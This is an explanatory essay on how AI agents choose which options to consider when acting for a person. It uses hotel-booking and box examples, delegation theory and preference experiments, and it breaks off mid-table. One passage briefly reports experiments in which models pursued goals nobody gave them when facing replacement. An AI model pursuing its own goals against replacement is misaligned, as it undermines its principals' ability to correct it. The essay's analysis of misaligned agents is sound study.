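# How AI agents choose which options to consider when acting for someone else

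## What it means for an agent to consider an option

Delegation means handing a decision, or part of one, to someone else. Economists have studied it since the 1970s as the principal-agent problem, in cases such as shareholders and the managers who run their company. The principal is the person for whom someone else decides. The agent is the party that searches, recommends or acts for the principal. Increasingly, the agent is an AI system, in particular a language model agent, which is a language model connected to tools that let it search the web, write emails or spend money. An option is an action that the agent could take or recommend in a given decision, such as booking a particular hotel room.

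Someone who delegates a choice usually also delegates the earlier job of working out what the options are. A traveller who asks an agent for a hotel room will probably think more about whether the agent has good taste than about which hotels it will look at, even though the traveller won't benefit from the best room in town if the agent never considers it.

OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that watches for apartments matching a budget and preferences. Meta's rival agent, Muse, can use the apps a user has opened to it to book travel, fill out forms and negotiate, according to *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026). Meta promises that Muse will ask before it buys anything, and *OpenAI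 brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots do the same.

That approval comes at the end, after the agent has found something. Muse also keeps an audit trail of its actions, which helps a user somewhat in understanding how it found that option, but the trail has no entry for a hotel that none of its searches returned.

### From a city full of rooms to one booking

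Suppose the traveller needs a room for two nights near a conference. The available options are all the rooms the agent could in fact book, whether or not it has come across them. This depends on the agent's tools as well as on the city. A guesthouse that takes bookings only by telephone is available to an agent that can place calls, and unavailable to one that can't. (An agent's reach, meaning the range of actions and decision problems open to it, can be wider or narrower than the principal's own; *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) mentions sophisticated manipulation as something an AI system might be able to do and a human might not.)

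The permitted options are the available ones that the principal allows the agent to choose. For example, the principal might rule out any room that costs more than €150 a night or has a shared bathroom.

The options an agent considers are the ones it evaluates, which economists call the consideration set. For example, an agent considers a hotel when it compares the hotel's price, location and other features with what the traveller wants, or with another hotel. Having the hotel's name in its search results is not enough. A language model agent may fail to consider a hotel because the search query doesn't return it, a filter removes it before any comparison, or the listing doesn't fit in the model's context window, which is the limited amount of text the model can work on at once. Such an omission doesn't mean the agent prefers other hotels, because it never evaluated this one.

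The shortlist is the set of options the agent shows the principal, and the chosen option comes from it. Some delegations have no shortlist. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) describes a spectrum. At one end, people evaluate recommendations and act on them without an agent's help. In the middle, an agent puts together a shortlist and leaves the final choice to the user. At the other end, the agent evaluates, decides and pays.

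The sequence runs from many options to one, but it is not quite a funnel. An agent can spend time evaluating a room it may not book, and it can miss dozens that it may. Permitted options and considered options are therefore two overlapping sets, and the agent chooses from the overlap. If *P* is the permitted set, *K* the considered set and *u*(*x*) the score that option *x* gets under the agent's objective, then an agent acting alone takes

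chosen option = the *x* in *K* ∩ *P* with the highest *u*(*x*).

So there are three places to look when a booking disappoints: the rules, the search and the scoring.

A principal who makes the final choice does not necessarily control the other steps. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole, who separated formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control of the decision) and held that real authority goes to whoever has the information and the initiative. A system that proposes the options can gain real authority even when managers still approve every decision. A traveller who picks one of three rooms proposed by an agent still makes a decision, but a smaller one than it may feel like.

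### The principal-agent problem

Jensen and Meckling gave the classic statement of the principal-agent problem in 1976, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates it for AI. A principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to the agent. If the agent's interests or information differ from the principal's, costs arise. The principal spends effort on monitoring, and the agent spends effort on giving assurances ("bonding"). There is usually still a residual loss, because the agent's decisions differ from the ones the principal would have made.

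Much of the theory concerns information asymmetry, where one party knows something relevant that the other does not. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes the two standard forms. With hidden information, or adverse selection, the agent knows something about itself before the job begins that the principal can't observe, as the seller of a used car knows whether it is defective. With hidden action, or moral hazard, the principal can't observe what the agent does during the job. In the hotel case, the traveller doesn't know beforehand what the agent's scoring favours, and can't see afterwards whether it compared sixty rooms or three. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) adds non-verifiability, where the principal may see what happened but be unable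 to prove it to a court or regulator.

Economists' usual remedy is to change what the agent stands to gain. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a gold mine whose owner can't see how hard the worker digs. Digging hard raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds, and the mine otherwise yields $500. On a fixed wage the worker has no reason to dig hard, so the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus, paid only for the large find, gives the worker a reason and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433. The bonus works because the worker knows how to dig hard but would rather not. It would do much less if the worker didn't know that a richer seam existed.

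Language model agents hold much information that their principals lack. Rauba and colleagues give three reasons. The principal doesn't see the text that has passed through an agent's context window unless the agent passes it on. The numerical parameters that produce the agent's behaviour are very hard to interpret, even for someone with access to them. And the agent reveals its reasoning selectively or not at all, so its explanation of a choice is typically reconstructed afterwards. The paper is mainly about AI supervisors handing subtasks to other AI agents, but all three points also apply to a person who has asked an agent to book a hotel.

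Whether such an agent has preferences that could differ from its principal's is disputed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, such as a desire for leisure or a bigger office. On this view, the agent can still act against its principal's wishes for two reasons. Nobody can specify an objective completely, so an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. The agent also reads sources, such as a vendor's page, that the principal never sees and might have distrusted. LaCroix likewise holds that an AI system's values are programmed, not inherent. "Programmed" is an imprecise description of language models, because nobody writes out a ranking of hotel rooms for them; they acquire one through training and instructions. Rauba and colleagues disagree, citing experiments in which models pursued goals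 that no one had deliberately given them, though some of this evidence comes from simulations in which the model faced replacement, a very different situation from booking a hotel.

A particular choice can be analyzed without settling whether the agent has intentions or a utility function. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), which examines whether personal agents recommend more expensive goods to users they infer to be rich, assumes neither and treats the agent as a function whose inputs and outputs a researcher can measure. Similarly, an agent's objective here means the ranking its choices follow, wherever that ranking came from, and misalignment means a difference between that objective and what the principal wants. A commission, a badly worded instruction or a quirk of training could each produce the same misaligned objective.

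### Six rooms, and two ways to end up in the wrong one

In a simplified version of the example, the city has only six rooms, all available. The middle column of the table gives each room's overall value to the traveller, including the effect of its price. The right-hand column gives each room's score under a misaligned agent's objective.

| Room | Value to the principal | Score under the misaligned agent's objective |
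|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 |
| B | 80 | 50 |
| C | 70 | 90 |
| D | 50 | 60 |
| E | 30 | 100 |
| F | 0 | 10 |

The size of the differences in the middle column matters, so moving from A to C leaves the traveller 30 points worse off. In the right-hand column, only the order matters, because the agent takes the available option with the highest score. Scores cannot be compared across the columns, so C's 90 does not mean that the agent "likes" C more than the traveller does.

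The table has the same structure as the standard economic model. In that model, as *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025) summarises it, every action has a value for the principal and a value for the agent, and the principal can announce in advance which actions she will accept. The agent observes these values and then proposes an action. Because the model assumes the agent observes the values of every action, its basic form cannot represent an option the agent has failed to notice, so it covers only half of what can go wrong here.

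Left free, the misaligned agent takes E, its top-scoring room. The traveller gets 30 when she could have had 100, a loss of 70.

Suppose an agent shares the traveller's values exactly, so the middle column is its objective too, but its search has found only C, D and E. It compares 70, 50 and 30 and books C. That is the right choice among the rooms it knows about, but the traveller still loses 30 because the search missed a better room.

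Suppose the misaligned agent, which has all six rooms in view, may book only rooms worth at least 70 to the traveller. This rule assumes that she can judge a room's value once someone shows it to her, even if she can't beforehand. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) describes a similar procedure, in which the agent proposes one option and the principal accepts it only if it falls in a set she announced beforehand. Rooms A, B and C meet the traveller's rule. The agent scores them 20, 50 and 90, so it books C. The traveller gets a room worth 70 to her, rather than the 30 she would have got without the rule, but this is again 30 less than she could have had.

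Two agents can make the same booking even though one didn't know about option A and would have taken it, while the other knew about A and ranked it fifth of six.

LaCroix writes that, in economic settings, differing preferences are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a principal-agent problem, and the traveller's case shows why. They are not necessary because she lost 30 points even with an agent that shared her values. They are not sufficient because, if she knew everything the agent knows, she could permit only room A and the misaligned agent would book it, though she would then hardly need an agent. LaCroix thinks AI changes the picture because an objective that no one can specify completely can be enough to cause trouble. That is true, but the six rooms suggest that the amount of trouble still depends on what the agent may choose and what it has noticed.

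The example also shows a limit to a claim by Rauba and colleagues that information asymmetry is not a problem in itself if incentives are fully aligned and agents report truthfully. The agent that found only C, D and E meets both conditions, because it wants what the traveller wants and can truthfully say that C is the best room it found. The claim holds when the agent knows more than the traveller, which is a common reason for hiring one, but fails when the agent is the one missing something. If the traveller hasn't heard of A either, there is no asymmetry between them, and she still loses the 30 points.

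The difference matters when the traveller tries to fix the problem. Suppose she hears about room A from a friend and tells the agent. The agent with the short search now compares A, C, D and E, and books A. The misaligned agent already had A among its options, so it books C again. If she instead gave the agent her own values, the misaligned agent would book A, but the other agent already has those values and would still book C. If she raised the bar from 70 to 90, only A would pass, so the misaligned agent would have to book it. The agent that had found only C, D and E would have no room it was allowed to book.

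## Deciding whether to delegate a decision

A traveller deciding whether to use an agent should compare the room it would get her with the one she would find herself. The six-room example instead measured every loss against room A, the best in the city, which she probably wouldn't have found. Suppose an evening of searching would have got her room D, worth 50. The agent that shares her values but has found only C, D and E gets her a room worth 70, so she should use it despite its poor search. The misaligned agent, if she leaves it free to choose, gets her a room worth 30, so she should book for herself.

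The principal has to decide whether to delegate before she knows which of these agents she has. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian, Chari, Sharvesh and Levinstein, December 2025) offers a method. The principal estimates the agent's accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its alignment and its reach, then compares what she expects from delegating with what she expects from choosing herself. Herrmann and colleagues point out that people already delegate decisions to others whose interests differ from theirs, such as financial advisers who charge fees their clients would rather not pay.

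### An agent with the same values but different beliefs

In the simplest case, the agent wants exactly what the principal wants and faces the same decisions, so only their beliefs differ. Each assigns a probability to every possible state of the world. The agent's probabilities depend on which state is the real one, since a well-informed agent believes different things in different circumstances. The principal isn't sure which state is real, so it doesn't know exactly what the agent believes.

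For example, suppose a concert tonight will make one side of a hotel noisy, and the traveller has to pick a side. A quiet room is worth 1 to her and a noisy one −1. She thinks each side is equally likely to be the quiet one, so she expects 0 whichever she picks. The agent gives the quiet side a probability of 80% if it is the front and 90% if it is the back. Either way the agent picks the quiet side, so she expects 1 from delegating. If the agent always gave 80% to the noisy side, she would expect −1 from delegating and would do better to guess. The numbers are from the paper, but the hotel example is not.

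A much more demanding question is whether she would let the agent take any decision at all, whatever the options. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, proved that she would if and only if she "totally trusts" it. Total trust is a condition on her estimates. Whenever she learns that the agent's estimate of some quantity is at least *t*, her own estimate must then be at least *t* too:

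E_π[*X* | E(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*, for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

where E_π is the principal's expected value and E is the agent's.

If total trust fails anywhere, it is easy to construct a decision that she shouldn't delegate. Suppose an agent estimates the value of rooms in round tens and, given an estimate of 70 or more for one room, she would expect that room to be worth only 60. The agent must choose between this room and another that is worth 69 for certain. If it estimates the first room at 70 or more, it books that room, and she expects 60. Otherwise it books the second, and she gets 69. She would expect to do better by booking the second room herself.

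It matters that *X* can be any quantity. Dorst had earlier proposed a condition that covered only probabilities, such as the probability that a hotel is quiet, but Dorst and colleagues found a case where a principal meets that condition and still shouldn't delegate. In their case, the principal gives three states probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, and a bet pays 29, −3 or −13 in those states, so she expects to lose 0.26 by taking it. The agent expects to gain at least 0.3 whichever state is real, so it would always take the bet if she delegated.

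The traveller can have total trust in the agent without copying its beliefs. The agent gives the front of the hotel an 80% chance of being quiet only when it is quiet, so once she learns that figure, she can be certain the front is quiet. The agent is underconfident, but she still gains by letting it choose.

Even so, few people would totally trust anyone. Dorst and colleagues show that total trust amounts to expecting the agent's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every quantity, by every reasonable measure of accuracy. People might trust a weather forecaster that much about rain, but not about other subjects. The theory is less complete for this limited trust. A principal who would delegate every decision that depends on a given question must totally trust the agent on that question, but Dorst and colleagues only conjecture that a principal with such trust would delegate all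 those decisions.

### Why delegating everything needs near-perfect alignment

The condition for delegating everything becomes stricter once the agent's values may differ too. Herrmann and colleagues imagine that the principal learns exactly what the agent believes and values. For every pair of actions, if she would then strictly prefer one to the other, the agent must strictly prefer it as well. Only the ranking has to match, so an agent that valued everything twice as much as she does would meet the condition.

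The proof shows that a single disagreement is enough to make some decision a bad one to delegate. Suppose that, for one possible combination of beliefs and values, the agent prefers an action the principal likes less. Then there is a decision in which the two actions have different results only if the agent has that combination. The agent takes the worse action whenever the choice matters, so the principal loses on average by delegating. In the six-room example, the misaligned agent would book E over A, and a principal who delegates every decision also delegates that one.

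The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that it could take either of two actions when it is indifferent between them. The set of actions must also be rich enough that any two can be spliced into a new action, which follows one of them in some states and the other in the rest. The theorem relies heavily on this last assumption, because it supplies the decisions that expose a disagreement.

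In practice, people usually delegate a narrower range of choices. The misaligned agent ranks rooms C, D and F in the same order as the traveller does, so if she only asks it to choose among those three, its strange ranking of A and E doesn't affect her.

Herrmann and colleagues make the same point with a bet that costs *x* and pays $1 if it rains. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent will say either 60% or 40%, and she considers it so underconfident that she takes 60% to mean certain rain and 40% to mean certain sunshine. She should let it bet for her at any price. Between 40 and 60 cents, it bets only when rain is coming, and outside that range it does what she would have done alone. They can still disagree after she hears its estimate. If it says 60% and the price is 90 cents, she would take the bet and the agent would refuse it. In the 2026 conference version, they make clear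 that this is a disagreement about probabilities, so the example, unlike that of rooms C, D and F, doesn't show that she can tolerate misaligned values.

In the rain bet, she can also take the agent's advice and still make the decision herself. At 90 cents, she would do best to ask for its forecast and place the bet herself, which gains her 10 cents half the time. The condition for delegation only compares letting the agent decide with deciding unaided. A principal with time to ask for advice and act on it may prefer that to either, though it saves her less effort than delegating.

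How well an agent's values match also depends on the person it acts for. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models a person who can act on a default, gather more information or delegate to generative AI. Part of the expected loss from delegating comes from the AI's bias relative to the average person. Another part comes from its failure to tailor the action to this particular person, and grows with the square of how unusual their preferences are. If the AI has no bias on average, people with unusual preferences are the least likely to delegate. For example, an agent's default choice of hotel is more likely to suit a traveller who wants what most guests want than one who can't sleep above the second floor.

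### How wider reach changes the decisions that come up

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent faces the same decisions as the principal. An AI agent with wider reach may face decisions that she would not, such as those in high-stakes automated negotiations. The principal then has to compare the decisions she would face with the ones the agent would face.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with boxes. Alice, the principal, faces one of three boxes at random. She can open it and get the payoff inside, which may be negative, or leave it shut and get nothing. Bob, the agent, shares Alice's beliefs and values but may face any of five boxes. Every payoff listed for a box is equally likely, and both open a box if its average payoff is at least zero.

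| Box | Possible payoffs | Average if opened | Decision | Who can meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2.00 | Open | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0.00 | Open | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave shut | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.50 | Open | Bob only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | Open | Bob only |

Alice averages (2 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.67. Bob averages (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5) / 5 = 1.90. Alice should therefore delegate, even if Bob charges a fee, as long as it is below 1.23. Herrmann and colleagues add that even an agent that tried to minimize her payoff would be worth using if its worst option were better for her than the best of her own.

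Bob gets one of the five boxes at random. If he could choose, he would open box 5 every time and average 5. He can't, so wider reach can make even a perfectly aligned agent do worse. If boxes 4 and 5 were empty, Bob's average would fall to 2 / 5 = 0.40, and Alice would do better alone. Reach here means which decisions come up. Having a longer list of rooms for one hotel booking is different and has its own dangers.

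The paper compares Alice and Bob by a score in which lower is better. The score adds the losses from opened boxes to the winnings missed in boxes left shut, then subtracts the winnings from opened boxes. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57, so Bob again does better. But the score differs from the average payoff with its sign reversed because it also adds the missed winnings, which can distort a comparison. For example, opening box 3 loses 1.67 on average and leaving it shut loses nothing, but both score 1.67. A principal who cares about what she ends up with should compare average payoffs.

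### Two experts who want something different

In another of the paper's examples, Bob has better information than Alice but is misaligned with her. One box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice would open it, for an average payoff of 2.00. Bob first looks into a different box, which lets him rule out one of the three values. But if he opens Alice's box, he also gets a bonus of 4 half the time and a penalty of 3 the other half. The paper describes Bob's utility as Alice's plus a constant, but the constant has to apply only when he opens Alice's box. If he got it either way, it would cancel out and he would choose as she would.

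If Bob has ruled out −5, he opens the box whether he has the bonus or the penalty. If he has ruled out 3, the box holds −5 or 8, for an average of 1.5. Alice would want it open, but he opens it only if he has the bonus. If he has ruled out 8, the average is −1. Alice would want it shut, but he again opens it if, and only if, he has the bonus. Alice gets a total of 23 over the twelve equally likely combinations of contents, ruled-out value and bonus or penalty, or about 1.92 on average. That is slightly less than 2.00, so she should keep the decision.

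If Bob had taken the same look inside but had no bonus or penalty, he would have earned her 14/6, or about 2.33. His information therefore adds 0.33 to what she earns, and his misalignment reduces it by 0.42.

The paper reaches the same conclusion, but its score for Bob, −0.917, doesn't follow the paper's own definition. The calculation counts two losses that Bob avoided as gains and leaves out two of his actual gains. Under the definition, his score is −1.00, still worse than Alice's −2.00. The conference version also gives −0.917.

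Another example has a more serious error. The box now contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, an average of −$12.50, so Alice leaves it shut and gets nothing. Bob again rules out one value, but he judges amounts by their square roots, so 225 counts as 15 and −400 as −20. Alice pays him $50. The paper concludes that she should delegate because Bob's risk aversion protects her from the −$400.

A direct count of the cases favours not delegating. Bob opens the box in six of the twelve equally likely cases. The payoffs in those six are −400, 25, 100, 100, 225 and 225, which add up to $275, an average of about $22.90 across all twelve cases. If Alice always pays the $50, she loses about $27.10 on average. If she pays only when Bob opens the box, as in the paper's detailed table, she still loses about $2.10. Leaving the box shut costs her nothing. The paper's main text and appendix also give different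 scores, though both favour delegation.

Bob would be worth hiring for a smaller fee, anything below about $22.90 if Alice always pays it, so the example can still support the paper's general point that a misaligned agent may be useful. It does not support the explanation about risk aversion. Taking square roots shrinks large losses as well as large gains, so Bob gives too little weight to the −$400. When he has ruled out $25, leaving −$400, $100 or $225, he opens the box. An agent with Alice's values and the same information would leave it shut, and would earn her about $29.20 before any fee.

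### Does the agent have a consistent set of values?

Both parties in this framework maximise expected utility, which means they give each outcome a value, weight that value by the outcome's probability and choose the action with the highest total. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) sets out the standard conditions under which someone's preferences fit this description. These include completeness, which means the person can compare any two gambles, and transitivity, which means that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C.

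Language models look fairly consistent in some tests. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that the models it studies make highly transitive economic choices and that all of them prefer more of a good thing to less. It treats their ability to ignore economically irrelevant features as a separate matter. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models each made twelve sets of choices, which varied in the severity of the cases and the order of presentation. Of the 60 sets, 36 fit a single ranking of moral principles, but no model's choices did so in all twelve of its sets.

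Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a stricter test. They took 100 statements describing outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model then chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements. If its values are coherent, it should pick a better version at least as often as a worse one when the alternative is the same. GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3% of comparisons without step-by-step reasoning and 58.6% with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%. A comparison counts as a failure if the model picks any version even slightly less often than a worse one, so these figures don't mean that the models choose at random. But it is hard to describe an agent with any utility function if it prefers one hotel to another, then switches to the other when the first adds free breakfast.

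A consistent ranking in one setting may also fail to carry over to another. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes, and the rankings predicted 94% of further choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that the best entry would bring about an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, judges preferred that work 76.8% of the time. Asking an agent to compare outcomes may tell a principal little about how hard it will work on her booking.

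Herrmann and colleagues accept that the assumption rarely holds. They defend it as an ideal for the principal to aim at, and also argue that if delegating everything is hard to justify with a rational and transparent agent, it must be harder with an opaque one. The second defence seems right, because if the principal's preferences are consistent and the agent's are not, the two must disagree about some pair of actions, and one disagreement is enough to rule out delegating everything.

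An agent's inconsistency is less of a problem when a person delegates only one kind of decision. The traveller needs to know how good the agent's bookings will be on average, and she can estimate that from its past bookings without working out whether a utility function explains them. The quality of those bookings also reflects any good hotels the agent overlooked. This theory, like the standard economic model, leaves out such oversights.

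### Can the principal put probabilities on the agent's reach?

Economists' models of delegation usually assume that the principal knows how far the agent's preferences differ from hers. *Behavioural feasible set* cites Dessein's (2002) result that delegation is efficient only when their preferences are close enough for the principal to rely safely on the agent's information. Herrmann and colleagues object that nobody knows an AI system's bias this precisely, so their model lets the principal be uncertain about it. But she still has to assign probabilities, including to decisions that the agent would face and she would not.

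These may be very hard to estimate. Alice knows what is in boxes 4 and 5, but someone who gives an AI agent access to a bank account and an email address may not even know what kinds of situation it could get into. It is also easy to misjudge an agent's abilities. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that a capable AI system may overestimate another system's abilities and give it a task that is too complex, and a person could make the same mistake.

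The box examples understate the problem because anyone can leave a box shut and get zero. An aligned agent with correct beliefs therefore never averages less than zero on any box, and at worst it wastes time on unfamiliar ones. In some real situations, every option leads to a loss. Suppose that one time in 200, Bob's wider reach gets him into a dispute that loses Alice 250 whatever he does. His average falls from 1.90 to about 0.64, and Alice would be slightly better off without him.

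A principal can try the agent out instead of guessing. Herrmann and colleagues simulate a principal who repeatedly chooses between acting and delegating, using a standard algorithm that favours whichever has worked better so far but keeps testing the other. The algorithm settled on the right choice as long as payoffs didn't vary too much. They recommend this approach only when the stakes are low or the decision comes up often. Limits on what the agent may do can help keep the stakes low. The traveller could let an agent book her weekend trips for a while and see how she likes the rooms. But if a costly dispute arises once in 200 bookings, there is about a 90% chance that her first 20 won't include one.

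## Telling the agent what the principal wants

A traveller who uses an agent has to tell it what kind of room she wants. The agent uses her answer first to decide where to look, and then to score the rooms it finds. Her words determine the search terms, the filters and the results it opens. Suppose she asks for "somewhere cheap near the conference centre", though she cares most about sleeping well. The agent sorts by price, reads the first page of results and never reaches a quiet guesthouse ten minutes further out that costs €8 more.

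*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. This can happen even when both are honest, because the traveller didn't mention layovers.

### Contracts with gaps

Lawyers and economists know this problem from contracts. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible circumstance, and hardly anyone can write one. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argued that AI designers are in the same position when they write a reward function, the rule that scores a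 system's behaviour.

People leave gaps in their instructions because they can't foresee everything, because thinking and drafting take effort, and because some things are hard to describe or verify. They also leave some gaps on purpose, to fill when they know more. A traveller who hasn't seen the prices yet may sensibly put off deciding how much a balcony is worth to her.

A partial instruction can also mislead the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an argument from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who pointed out that a school that pays teachers by test scores will get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so it may do better to pay a fixed salary. Similarly, an agent can sort hotels by price but not by how pleasant they are. A traveller who asks for a hotel that is "as cheap as possible, and pleasant" may get one that is very cheap but not very pleasant.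 She might do better not to mention price unless she has a real limit.

Human agents handle gaps in their instructions fairly well. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract never mentioned, because breaking it would bring a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems must learn to predict which actions a community would judge wrongful and weigh that judgment against taking them. Language models have since learned much of this common sense from their training text.

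The main objection is that the mover's common sense depends on institutions that don't carry over easily to AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves say that external penalties, such as damages or lost work, seem hard to apply to AI. They also distinguish a community's norms from an individual's preferences. This distinction is the bigger problem for choosing a hotel, because an agent can learn from norms not to lie about the number of guests, but not whether this traveller would prefer a bath or a balcony.

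Later work has mostly extended the argument. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies it to language models, which have far too many possible outputs for anyone to specify the right reward for each. LaCroix adds that an agent may have several principals. If the traveller's employer is paying, even a perfect description of what the traveller wants leaves out what the employer wants. LaCroix therefore treats alignment as something for institutions to keep negotiating, rather than a specification someone could finish.

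### What each way of conveying preferences leaves out

A principal can express almost anything in a written instruction, including exceptions ("quiet, unless it's more than 20 minutes away") and reasons. But she leaves out whatever she didn't think of, and the agent has to guess what she means by words like "cheap".

A ranked list of criteria is easier to apply and check, but it leaves out how much of one criterion the principal would give up for another. An agent that takes "price first, then quiet" literally would pick a €99 room above a nightclub instead of a silent room at €100. Strict ranking suits requirements the principal wouldn't trade for anything, such as wheelchair access. For other criteria, the principal would need to give weights, and few people know how many euros a quiet night is worth to them.

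Examples help when the principal knows what she likes but can't describe it. But they don't include her reasons. If she names two hotels she loved and both have gardens, the agent may look for gardens when she liked the beds. Her examples also come from hotels she already knows, so they may steer the search towards similar ones.

Past bookings take no effort to provide, at least if the agent already has them, and they show trade-offs she actually made. But they also reflect her budget at the time and the hotels she happened to see. If she has never stayed in a guesthouse, she may dislike guesthouses or may never have come across one. (An agent that reads her email could infer much more, which raises problems of its own.)

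If the agent asks questions, the principal doesn't have to guess what it needs to know. But answering takes up her time, and the agent won't ask about stairs if it has no idea that they might matter.

### An experiment on stating and showing

Ellis and Huang compared written instructions with past choices. They recruited US adults online between February and April 2026 and analysed the results of 267. Each person chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. Their bonus could depend on what an agent chose, so they had a reason to write good instructions. They then made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these to test the agents.

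A copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that knew nothing about a person matched 65% of that person's new choices. A copy that saw only the instructions matched 71%, and one that saw the person's 13 earlier choices matched 74%. Seeing just two earlier choices worked as well as the instructions if they came from the more difficult problems, but two from easy problems raised the figure only to 68%.

The weakness seems to lie in what people write rather than in the use of written instructions. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, the match rate was 73%, not statistically different from the rate for the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's averaged 239. Ellis and Huang conclude that people have trouble putting their preferences into words, though some may not have wanted to write that much for a small bonus.

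Individual results varied widely around the average. Choices worked better for 46% of people, instructions worked better for 28%, and the rest did equally well with both. Instructions did particularly badly for people whose choices often broke the rules of expected utility, for example by reversing a preference when the chances of both prizes shrank by the same factor. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Of those who did better with one method, 56% picked the better agent, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

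The main results were similar with GPT-5.4, but the two models treated conflicting information differently. When a model had both the choices and the instructions, and they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A traveller who gives an agent both her booking history and a note saying she wants something different this time can't be sure which the agent will follow.

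The design favoured past choices because the new problems closely resembled the old ones, and an agent scored a match even when it copied what the person would regard as a mistake. More importantly for hotels, the agent was always given both lotteries and never had to search for options. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an agent with someone's past choices would find better options. If those choices were all chain hotels, it might do worse than an agent with a short note.

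### People expect the agent to share their tastes

People may also write short instructions because they think the agent needs little guidance. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* reports an experiment from January 2025 in which 300 people in the US made choices in nine economic problems. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, for a human user. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of GPT-4o's answer. The table gives average results for four of the problems.

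| Problem | People's own choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens wagered, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, but the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. On a scale from 0 (the human average) to 1 (GPT-4o's average), these averages fell between 0.08 and 0.20.

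Individuals also projected their own tastes onto the model. For every ten extra tokens someone wagered in the first problem, they predicted, on average, that the model would wager almost four more. People with more experience of AI tools didn't make noticeably better predictions. In September 2025, another 300 people predicted other people's choices instead. They projected their own tastes about as strongly, but their average predictions were more accurate.

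GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may make choices closer to what people expect. The researchers think individual projection, in which people expect a model to share their own tastes, is likely to last longer. People with different tastes can't all be right about the same model, however good it is.

The paper's theory shows that improving the agent can even leave such people worse off. Suppose someone notices only half of an agent's bias, and her loss from delegating is the square of the full bias. She would lose 1 on average by acting on a rough guess. With a bias of 2.1, she expects to lose about 1.10 by delegating, so she doesn't delegate. If a better model lowers the bias to 1.9, she expects to lose only about 0.90. If she would lose more than that by working out the answer herself, she delegates and actually loses 3.61.

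The subjects wrote no instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that projection makes instructions shorter. But a traveller probably won't think to mention nightclubs if they assume any sensible agent would avoid a room above one.

### Exaggerating to get past an agent's caution

Someone who notices an agent's bias may try to correct for it by overstating what she wants. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) shows how this can go wrong. A user wants an email that is both funny and professional. She tells the agent how much weight to give humour, which also determines the weight on professionalism because the squares of the two weights add up to 1. Her true weights are 0.79 for humour and 0.61 for professionalism.

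The agent's designer has built in a fixed penalty for humour. A designer might add such a penalty out of caution, while a sponsor could have other reasons. The agent multiplies each email's qualities by the weights the principal states, adds the results, subtracts the penalty and returns the email with the highest score. The last three columns of the table, calculated from the paper's numbers, show the agent's scores for three weights she might state.

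| Email | Humour | Professionalism | Penalty | True value to the user | Score if she states 0.72 | Score if she states 0.79 | Score if she states 0.90 |
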